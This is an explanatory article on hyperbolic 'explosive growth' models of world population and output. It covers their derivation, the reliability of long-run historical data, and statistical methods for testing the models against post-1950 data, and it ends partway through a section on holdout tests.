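# How well explosive growth models fit recent economic and population data

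## What is an explosive growth model, and what does it predict?

A long-run explosive model is a growth model that is fitted to very long series of population or output estimates and reaches infinity at a finite date when extended forward. In such a model, a larger population or economy grows at a higher percentage rate, so its growth keeps accelerating. The models come from demography and economic history, and in recent years researchers have also used them in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could speed up economic growth.

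The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage. The quantity here is either world population or gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Tom Davidson of the research funder Open Philanthropy reported in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that annual GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The oldest figures are very rough, but few people doubt that growth was once far slower than it is now.

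### The hyperbolic equation

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes equally long. It is superexponential when the rate itself rises over time and the doublings get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is the superexponential kind that most long-run explosive models use. Its equation, in the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

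dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is population or GWP, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on y, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. At B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP, doubling GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%.

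Starting from a level y₀ at time zero, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

For any B above 0, the expression in brackets shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), the explosion date. Because the exponent outside the brackets is negative, y grows without limit as t approaches that date.

The formula looks as if it needs s and the starting level, but a substitution removes both. The growth rate at time zero is s·y₀^B, so the time to the explosion date is simply

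years left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

An economy growing at 3% a year with B = 0.55 would explode in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. A population growing at 1% a year with B = 1 would explode in 100 years. A small B delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. At 3% growth and B = 0.1, it would happen in about 333 years.

Most of the growth comes late. The table compares the first of these examples with an economy that keeps growing at 3%.

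| Years from now | Growth rate on the hyperbolic curve | Output on the hyperbolic curve (today = 1) | Output at a steady 3% (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 55 | 32% | 76 | 5.2 |

After twenty years the two economies still look much alike, which is one reason why short stretches of data discriminate poorly between the curves.

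In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed an equation of this kind for human population and extrapolated it to an explosion on Friday, 13 November 2026. They also pointed out that the doubling time on a hyperbolic curve is a fixed fraction of the time left. With B = 1 the fraction is one half, so a population with 100 years left doubles in 50 years, again in 25, again in 12.5, and so on. The population becomes infinite at the end of the 100 years because infinitely many doublings fit into them.

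Not all superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026) gives the general condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of feedback loops in AI research. If dy/dt = f(y), then y reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/f(y), taken from the starting level upwards, is finite. (Each small increase in y takes a time equal to its size divided by f(y), and the integral adds up those times.) The integral is infinite when f(y) = y·log(y), so y eventually outgrows every exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not by itself evidence for a hyperbola, and an explosion date depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data.

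In the forecasting literature, "explosive growth" means GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter threshold, requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes a rapid recovery from a disaster. "Explosive" describes how fast the economy grows, while "hyperbolic" describes the shape of the curve. A hyperbolic economy growing at 0.1% a year is far below the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an economy with no technological progress that could grow at a steady rate above 30% a year if firms could build AI workers cheaply enough. In the table's example, the hyperbolic economy crosses the threshold after about 55 years, six years before its explosion date.

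### Why a larger world might grow faster

The equation itself does not explain why growth would depend on population size. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may improve each person's living conditions. Economists later replaced this with a more specific explanation based on feedback between ideas and people.

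Suppose each person has some small chance of inventing something useful. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions. Economists call inventions non-rival because one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Every farmer can use the same better way to grow wheat, for example, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. Where food is scarce, higher output keeps more people alive, and the larger population produces more inventions. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it, as population was under these conditions. He regards the assumption that population is accumulable as the most distinctive feature of long-run explosive models.

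Non-rivalry also explains why the loop accelerates. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, works through an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, since the economy could copy everything it already had. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each of the four rises by four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology were held fixed, growth would not accelerate.

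### Kremer's derivation and the parameter φ

The economist Michael Kremer turned this story into an equation for population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from a production function

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

in which Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land.

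Next comes the assumption that Thomas Malthus made famous. Population rises when income per person is above some level ȳ and falls when income is below it. The level ȳ need not be bare physical subsistence; it is whatever income keeps population constant. In the simple version population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ, and technology alone determines how many people the world can support:

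p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The last ingredient is an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves. Kremer first assumes that the growth rate of A is g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two relations gives

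growth rate of population = (g/(1−α))·p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Since income per person is constant, GWP is ȳ times population and follows the same curve.

The derivation applies to the whole world, or to regions cut off from one another, not to individual countries. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer because it could use inventions from everywhere.

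Kremer's first idea equation makes a strong assumption: a given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version,

dA/dt = g·p·A^φ

where the parameter φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Knowledge may help further research, an effect that economists call "standing on shoulders", or the easy discoveries may already be gone, which they call "fishing out". At φ = 1 the equation reduces to Kremer's first one. At φ = 0 the same number of people adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, so each further 1% takes more effort than the last. Below zero even the absolute gains become harder. Kremer rules out values above 1, because the growth rate of technology would then rise faster and faster even with a constant population, and twentieth-century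 growth in income per person did nothing of the kind.

Putting Jones's equation through the same steps gives a population growth rate proportional to p^B, with

B = 1 − (1−φ)(1−α)

Growth still depends on the size of the population, though less strongly when φ is lower. With α at two-thirds and φ at 0, B is two-thirds. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' work on twentieth-century research in the United States gives a much more pessimistic value, φ = −2.1, which makes B very slightly negative, so growth is no longer hyperbolic. But this version of the model treats everything except labour as fixed. When Kremer adds capital that can grow, the term (1−α) is replaced by the share of land alone. With a land share of 0.1, even φ = −2.1 leaves B at about 0.7. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without ending hyperbolic growth, as long as the number of people looking for them rises fast enough.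 Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that an economy in which AI does the work still has increasing returns across a wide range of plausible values, despite diminishing returns to research.

Explosive growth depends mainly on the condition about people. If something other than the food supply sets population growth at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology in Jones's equation with φ below 1 settles at n/(1−φ), and growth is exponential. This result is the core of semi-endogenous growth models. Kremer shows that a single idea equation can cover both cases if research output also rises slightly faster than population. With φ at 0.4 and an exponent of 1.2 on population, the equation yields hyperbolic growth with B = 1 while output limits population, and steady technological growth of 2% a year once population grows at 1% for other reasons. Hyperbolic growth requires higher output to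 lead to more births, and falling birth rates in richer societies have since broken that link.

### How to read the infinity

No economy can produce an infinite output. The economist Robert Solow objected to models that imply a quantity will pass every bound by a fixed date, rather than just pass any given bound eventually. Defenders of the models largely agree that infinite output is impossible, but dispute what this implies about the models. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and compares the hyperbola to the exponential curve that describes the early spread of something that later levels off. Davidson similarly argues that scientific models often work well within a certain range and fail outside it. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that such infinities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

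The equation omits, among other things, feedback delays and natural resources. It treats growth as continuous, with every improvement feeding back instantly. Ord proves that if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, however short, the quantity can grow enormously but cannot reach infinity at a finite date. A loop that runs through births has such a minimum, since children take years to become inventors. Roodman simulated an economy whose production uses up a slowly renewing stock of natural resources, and the approaching explosion turned into a collapse.

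This reading keeps the models from being absurd, but if the curve must fail somewhere before the explosion date, the equation doesn't determine where. It might fail at growth of 300% a year, when physical limits bind, or at 3%. The models can still be tested on the path before the explosion date, where the growth rate has to keep rising.

Growth has not followed this hyperbolic pattern since the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, according to Roodman, had halved by 2020. With B = 1, the formula for years left gives 48 years at the peak rate and about 95 at the later one, so the predicted explosion was about twice as far away in 2020 as in 1968. In the technologically leading countries, output per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 without accelerating. Even constant growth conflicts with a hyperbola, because each year at the same rate pushes the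 explosion date back by a year. For GWP, Roodman's fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047. A simple hyperbola with B = 0.55 ending in that year implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but the average rate since 2000 had been about 3.7%.

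## What do the long-run and recent data show, and how accurate are they?

Reliable figures for the world's population and output begin around 1950. Kremer and Roodman fitted their curves to series that go back 12,000 years or more, and for most of that time nobody counted people or measured what they produced.

### Population before modern censuses

Genetic and archaeological evidence can tell us something about particular regions and periods, but Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, judges neither good enough to yield a world total. World totals therefore come from "educated guess-work", in which an author collects regional figures from earlier books, old censuses and estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed, adjusts them to fit known history, and adds them up.

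For the time before farming, Kremer and Roodman both use three population figures from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE corresponds to 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, called Deevey's numbers forty-year-old speculations from a single source and replaced them with two newer estimates. Roodman went back to Deevey because the replacements looked no better. One came from genetic evidence about the size of the breeding population that modern humans descend from, which can be much smaller than the number of people alive. The other, a 1984 calculation of half a million people, appears to contain an arithmetic error, since its stated density and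 area multiply to 9.65 million.

The main source for population from 10,000 BCE onward is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones made estimates region by region. They were frank about its limits, and Newberry quotes their joke that on rare occasions they "pulled figures out of the sky". Newberry also notes that they based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

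Climate modellers often use a different source, the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which reconstructs past land use and therefore needs population figures for every part of the world. Version 3.2 (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*) takes its population figures after 1950 from the United Nations and most of the earlier ones from McEvedy and Jones, the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci and the economic historian Angus Maddison. But Maddison filled gaps with McEvedy and Jones's numbers and relied heavily on them before 1500. Livi-Bacci took his figures for the earlier dates from Jean-Noël Biraben, who collated published figures and then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s.

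The sources agree largely because their authors copied from one another. Roodman notes that published totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, warns that this agreement does not show that the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same".

Guesswork can also determine the shape of the historical population curve. The demographer John Durand graded the historical population estimates that Colin Clark published in 1967 and gave most of them the lowest mark because they rested on assumed growth rates rather than evidence from the time and place. Fitting a growth model to such estimates partly recovers the growth rate that an earlier author assumed.

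For some dates the sources do disagree. The table compares Kremer's series, as De Long reproduces it, with HYDE 3.2, in millions of people.

| Year | Kremer | HYDE 3.2 | HYDE's lower and upper estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 500 | 195 | 253 | 101 to 406 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 |
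| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 |

Newberry calls HYDE "essentially identical" to McEvedy and Jones, Kremer's main source. That is fair from 1700 onward, but HYDE's population estimate for 5000 BCE is almost four times as high. As a result, early growth accelerates much less in HYDE. In Kremer's series, population grew by about 0.004% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year over the next 5,000 years, a roughly sixteenfold increase in the growth rate. In HYDE, the rate less than doubled, from 0.03% to 0.05%.

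### Output before national accounts

Estimating world output requires figures for both population and income per person. Almost everyone starts with Maddison, who calculated GWP for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and a growing number of later dates. His figures are in international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Economists at the University of Groningen continue his work as the Maddison Project. Its latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022.

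Much of the early data is assumed. According to De Long, Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2% a year in western Europe.

To build a series going back a million years, De Long inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 international dollars. In a Malthusian world, faster population growth should likewise be a sign of higher income, so De Long applied the same slope to the distant past. This gives an income of about $340 per person for a population that hardly grows and about $457 for one growing at 0.1% a year. De Long's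 GWP estimates before 1820 therefore contain no evidence about output beyond what is already in the population figures.

De Long measured the slope while the world was leaving the Malthusian regime, then applied it to the regime itself. Roodman doubts that it holds there. Maddison's later estimates, which allow a rough check, show income falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method instead gives a rise from $404 to $494 by 1000, then only to $512 by 1500.

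De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. William Nordhaus had argued that standard measures understate growth because they miss improvements in the quality and variety of products. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over the two centuries. GWP rises 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. De Long published both versions, calling the unadjusted one "ex-Nordhaus". The adjustment makes the long-run acceleration look sharper because all the extra growth falls after 1800. Roodman leaves it out, pointing out that products also improved between 800 and 1800 and that nobody can say by how much.

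Roodman's GWP series combines several of these sources. Its population figures come from Deevey up to 25,000 BCE and then mainly from McEvedy and Jones. For income per person, Roodman uses $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onward. For dates in between, he assumes the logarithm of income rises in proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population grows more than fortyfold while income per person rises by only about a sixth, so ancient GWP in this series is nearly proportional to population.

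The interpolation can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, since the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

### What the error ranges mean for a test

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give their population figures an uncertainty of ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700 and ±75% for the year 1. For 10,000 BCE they write 95%, but their range in millions is closer to the ±100% that Roodman uses. They based these ranges on the spread of published estimates and their own judgement. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and nobody has assigned them a probability. The team also gives a second range twice as wide, which for the year 1 would extend below zero people.

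A growth model uses rates of change, which can be much less certain than the levels. HYDE's central figures for the years 1 and 500 imply that population grew by 0.02% a year. If the errors in the two figures run in opposite directions, the stated ranges allow anything from a decline of 0.28% a year to growth of 0.39%. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because an author who overestimates the population of the Roman Empire in one century is likely to do so in the next, and an error shared by both dates leaves the growth rate unchanged. Even so, short-term fluctuations in the ancient record carry very little information.

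Average growth rates over thousands of years are more reliable. Even if HYDE's figure for 10,000 BCE is far too high and its figure for the year 1 too low, population growth between those dates averaged only about 0.1% a year, well below the rate of roughly 1% around 2020. We can therefore be confident that growth accelerated over the very long run, but much less confident about the exact path it took. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that premodern data are too poor to show a smooth curve.

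Roodman allows for the errors by giving uncertain observations less weight. The weight is 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is HYDE's error as a fraction. An observation from 10,000 BCE, with h = 1, counts a third as much as one from 2000, while one from the year 1 counts about half as much and one from 1700 about nine-tenths. This weighting accounts for random noise, but not for a mistake that several authors have copied or an interpolation that makes the series smoother than history was. Roodman declined to use HYDE's population figures because their evenly spaced interpolations look like extra data but add no information.

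This difference in accuracy affects any test that compares ancient data with modern data. When a fitted curve misses world population after 1950 by more than a few per cent, errors in the recent data are too small to explain the gap, but errors in the older data might explain it, because those data help determine B and s. Recent figures for output are less reliable than those for population, given Nordhaus's argument about new goods. That problem probably affects the level of measured growth more than its changes from decade to decade, unless the rate at which standard measures miss improvements has changed a lot.

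### Growth since 1950

The table gives average growth in per cent a year.

| Period | World population | GWP | GWP per person | US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 (1950–73) |
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 (1950–73) |
| 1970–80 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 (1973–95) |
| 1980–90 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 (1973–95) |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | about 3 | about 1.5 | 2.6 (1995–2001) |
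| 2000–19 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 (2001–07) |
| 2024–25 | about 1 | 3.4 | about 2.5 | – |

The world figures up to 1990 come from De Long's ex-Nordhaus series, which relies on Maddison for these years. De Long's numbers for 2000 were projections and turned out somewhat too high, so the 1990s row uses later estimates from HYDE for population and from Roodman for output. In Roodman's series, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. The American figures come from *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016), which measures growth mostly between business-cycle peaks, so the periods do not match the decades exactly.

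For the last row, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts world growth at 3.3% in 2024, and a table of IMF figures from the Australian Industry Group (2026) gives 3.5% for 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecasts 3.0% for 2026, with war hurting energy importers, and 3.4% for 2027. The row leaves out 2020 to 2023 because the pandemic and recovery obscured the trend.

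World population, GWP and income per person all grew fastest in the 1960s, with population growth peaking in 1968. GWP grew by about 5.2% a year between 1960 and 1965, though it had grown almost exactly as fast between 1950 and 1955. Population growth has fallen in every decade since the 1960s, while GWP growth fell until the 1990s and then partly recovered. Income per person drove that recovery, growing a percentage point faster after 2000 than in the 1990s.

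Demographers expect population growth to keep slowing until it stops. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth would average less than 0.4% a year until the peak. The UN estimates an 80% probability that population will peak this century, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. The 2024 edition was still the newest on the UN Population Division's website in autumn 2026.

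In a paper published in August 2026, economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University project that population will peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that the average number of children per woman may already have fallen to about 2.2 or lower, close to the level needed for each generation to replace itself. The two projections differ by some thirty years and more than a billion people, but population growth does not speed up again in either.

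### Frontier growth and catch-up growth

GWP per person can rise in two ways. The richest countries can develop new technology and better ways of working, which is frontier growth. Poorer countries can adopt what already exists elsewhere, which is catch-up growth and can be much faster.

Economists usually treat the United States as the frontier economy. Its output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Jones finds slightly slower growth before 1929 (1.8% a year) than between 1929 and 2007 (2.2%), but since 1950 periods of faster and slower growth have alternated without a clear upward trend. Output per hour in American business, a closer measure of productivity, grew by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.6% from 1973 to 1995, almost 3% from 1995 to 2007 and 1.7% from 2007 to 2013.

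Over longer periods, growth at the frontier did accelerate. Jones combines western Europe and the United States and finds that output per person grew 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. Roodman instead uses France, which was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good wage and price records from 1280. Researchers asking whether technology is advancing ever faster should look at a frontier series as well as GWP.

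The last rows of the table show why. World income per person grew by 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2019, while US income per person grew by only 1.7% a year from 2001 to 2007, before the financial crisis. The most natural explanation is catch-up in Asia and other poorer regions. In October 2025 the IMF projected growth of around 1.5% for advanced economies and just above 4% for emerging and developing ones.

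GWP growth can even speed up when no country's growth does, because the faster-growing countries come to produce a larger share of world output. Suppose rich countries grow steadily at 2% a year and poorer ones at 6%. GWP growth then rises from 2.8% to 4% a year as the poorer countries' share of world output rises from a fifth to half. This acceleration ends when the poorer countries approach the frontier and slow down, as Japan did. On that reasoning, the conventional forecast that Roodman set out to test is that GWP growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

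## How can a model of thousands of years be tested on a few decades?

On a hyperbolic curve, growth should have kept speeding up after 1950, so recent decades are the obvious place to test the models. But chance events also affect growth, so no curve will fit every data point. A useful test needs a way to decide how far the data must be from the curve to count as evidence against it. Fitting a curve to the level of population or output doesn't provide one. Regressing growth rates on levels gives a rough standard, and a model that treats growth as partly random gives an explicit one.

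### Curves fitted to levels

The oldest method adjusts the constants of a hyperbola until the curve fits the data closely. Korotayev and Malkov (2012) did this in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, using Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of the data's squared deviations from their average.

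The fits used a simple hyperbola, C/(t₀ − t), and a quadratic one, C/(t₀ − t)², where t₀ is the explosion date. In Roodman's notation, the scale exponent B is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| Series, 1–1973 | Curve | R² | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simple hyperbola | .9991 | 2014 |
| Population | Quadratic hyperbola | .9963 | 2065 |
| GWP | Simple hyperbola | .9956 | 1987 |
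| GWP | Quadratic hyperbola | .9986 | 2005–06 |

All four fits look nearly perfect, but the two population curves reach infinity 51 years apart. The simple GWP curve reaches infinity only fourteen years after its data end.

R² is a weak test here because it measures misses in absolute amounts, and nearly all the output in the record is recent. For 1700, the simple GWP curve gives $794 billion in 1990 international dollars, twice the $397 billion in Roodman's series. That miss barely affects R² because it equals only about 2.5% of GWP in 1973. On thirteen dates from Roodman's series between the years 1 and 1973, the curve has an R² of 0.993 even though it is 46% to 100% too high at every date up to 1870.

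Curves with quite different shapes also get a high R². An exponential that grows at 4% a year and passes through the 1973 figure has an R² of 0.98 on the same thirteen dates. But it puts GWP in 1700 at less than half a billion dollars, about a thousandth of the estimate, and GWP in the year 1 at far less than a cent. Any curve that stays low for centuries and then rises steeply at the right time will get a high R² on these data.

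Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had the same difficulty fitting data up to the late 1990s. They called direct fits "highly degenerate" because many combinations of explosion date and exponent had typical errors within a few per cent of one another. They therefore fixed the explosion date in advance and plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left until that date. A hyperbola on such a plot is a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. Roodman suspects that Von Foerster and colleagues also chose their date informally before fitting the other parameters.

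The exponent then depends on the chosen date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) cites Johansen and Sornette's exponents on the time left as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for explosions in 2030, 2040 and 2050. These correspond to B values of about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. When Johansen and Sornette let the date vary freely, they got 2078 and an exponent of 1.9, or a B of about 0.53. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that other authors have fitted Von Foerster's formula to newer data and found exponents from 0.7 to 1.

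Johansen and Sornette also found that a later explosion date fits the recent data better and the early data worse. This suggests that a single hyperbola may have the wrong shape, since one with the right shape would fit both periods with the same date. Errors in the ancient estimates could also produce this conflict. Either way, forecasters have good reason to prefer the later dates, which fit the more accurate data.

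### Plots of reciprocals

Plotting the reciprocal, 1/y, instead of y makes departures from a hyperbola easier to see. If B is 1, 1/y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the explosion date. When growth drops below the hyperbolic path, the line bends upward. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2015) found that the reciprocal of world GDP followed a straight line from 1000 to about 1955, on course to reach zero in 1972. The line then bent upward, and growth became roughly exponential.

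This plot has the opposite bias to R². Nielsen points out that it magnifies deviations when the quantity is small. For the year 1, the data point lies 77% away from the fitted curve. The plot also squeezes the large modern values together just above zero. Nielsen's line implies a GWP of about $1,980 billion in 1913, which is 28% below the $2,767 billion in Roodman's series. On the plot, that gap is less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000, so a reader would probably miss it. The plot could therefore easily hide a change in the path of world growth, although Nielsen concluded from the straight line that the Industrial Revolution had not caused one.

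Dates read from these plots are therefore imprecise. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits a slightly different line to world GDP, one that reaches zero in 1979, and dates the departure to about 1950. It dates the departure of world population to about 1963. Yakovenko, also using reciprocals, dates population's departure from the hyperbola to after 2000. But Yakovenko's fitted curve, which becomes infinite in 2030, gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the world had 6.1 billion. Population growth had been slowing for three decades by then. A reciprocal plot can show that growth left the curve, but it doesn't give the probability that chance produced the departure.

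### Regressions of growth on size

The hyperbolic equation relates growth rates to levels, so comparing the two is a more direct test. Kremer calculated the average growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates and compared it with the population at the earlier date. For example, population rose from 3,019 million in 1960 to 3,693 million in 1970. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.20, which over ten years gives average growth of 2.0% a year. Kremer's table provides 37 such growth rates, the first for an interval of 700,000 years and the most recent for intervals of ten years.

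This is a harder test than R² on levels, because an exponential curve can rise steeply enough to match the levels, but its constant growth rate would give a slope of zero here. The method also doesn't require an explosion date.

If an author underestimates the population at the start of an interval, the calculated growth rate is too high, which makes growth look less dependent on population than it was. There are also few modern observations. Only four of the 37 growth rates come from after 1950, while 27 come from when the world had fewer than a billion people.

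Roodman objects that the regression uses the same formula for intervals of every length. The formula sets growth over an interval equal to a predicted amount plus a random error. If this is correct for five-year intervals, it cannot also be correct for ten-year intervals. A shock in the first five years changes the size of the economy, which then changes its growth in the next five, so growth over the full ten years follows a more complicated formula.

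In a simple example, an economy starts at size 1, and its growth rate in each period is 50% multiplied by its size. Without shocks, it grows to 1.5, then 2.6, then 6.1. If good luck adds 20 percentage points to growth in the first period only, it grows to 1.7, 3.1 and 8.1. If bad luck subtracts 20 points, it grows to 1.3, 2.1 and 4.4. Both shocks move the economy 0.2 from its no-shock size after one period, but after three periods the lucky economy is 2.0 larger and the unlucky one 1.6 smaller. Over long intervals, very high outcomes are therefore more likely than an ordinary symmetrical error distribution implies.

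To measure how much the inconsistency matters in practice, Roodman simulated artificial histories with 36 observations each, spaced like the real ones, and tried to recover the known value of B. Estimates from the regression had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's own method. The regression estimates were also too high by 0.019 on average, which is small next to a B of about 0.55. Roodman acknowledges that his method was bound to do well because the simulations came from the model it assumes. The inconsistency therefore makes regression estimates less precise, but it does not undermine the broad finding that growth rose with size.

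### Growth as a partly random process

Roodman's alternative is a stochastic diffusion, an equation for a quantity that moves continuously and is subject to random shocks at every moment. Writing Y for GWP, the equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The part multiplied by dt is the drift, the direction GWP tends to move. It contains the hyperbolic term from the first section and a term δ·Y for steady depreciation or appreciation. The part multiplied by dW is the noise. W is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time, so a typical random movement over four years is twice as large as over one. The constant σ sets the overall size of the noise. One set of constants now applies to intervals of any length, because a long interval is many short ones added together.

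Roodman chose this particular noise term because it makes the equation solvable. The trick is to follow X = Y^(−B) instead of Y. When B is 1, X is the reciprocal that Nielsen plotted. With noise and depreciation included, X no longer falls in a straight line but follows

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and economists later adopted it in finance. For any starting value, an exact formula gives the probability distribution of X at any later date. Converting X back into Y gives the distribution of GWP.

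With that formula, Roodman can fit the model by maximum likelihood. For a trial set of values for s, B, δ and σ, the formula gives a probability density for each observed GWP figure, given the figure before it. Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of the whole series, and the fitted values are those that make it largest. The width of each distribution depends on the time between the two figures, so the same method can handle gaps of 5,000 years and nine years.

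Researchers can also use likelihoods to compare models. Setting s to zero removes the hyperbolic term and leaves an exponential with noise, which Roodman found does far worse. This result rules out a single constant growth rate over the last 12,000 years, but not growth that accelerated and then stopped accelerating. Hanson described a similar series quite well as a combination of three exponential modes.

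The solvable noise term ties the size of shocks to B, the same parameter that governs acceleration. The noise in the percentage growth rate is σ·Y^(B/2), so it grows with the economy. At Roodman's preferred values, the noise in one year's growth has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about 10 points in 2019. Actual GWP growth varied much less between 1950 and 2019, staying between about −1% and 7% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Roodman warns that the restriction may misestimate the randomness of economic history, and it appears to overestimate it by a lot for the modern period. This makes the predicted distributions very wide, so even a serious shortfall can lie well inside them.

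### Holdout tests and predicted quantiles

A model fitted to all the data has already adjusted to the decades that are supposed to test it. In a holdout test, the researcher fits the model to earlier data only and then compares its predictions with what came next. For example, Korotayev and Malkov's simple GWP curve was fitted to data up to 1973 and has an R² above .99. Extended seven years to 1980, it gives $32.6 trillion, 63% more than the $20.0 trillion in Roodman's series.

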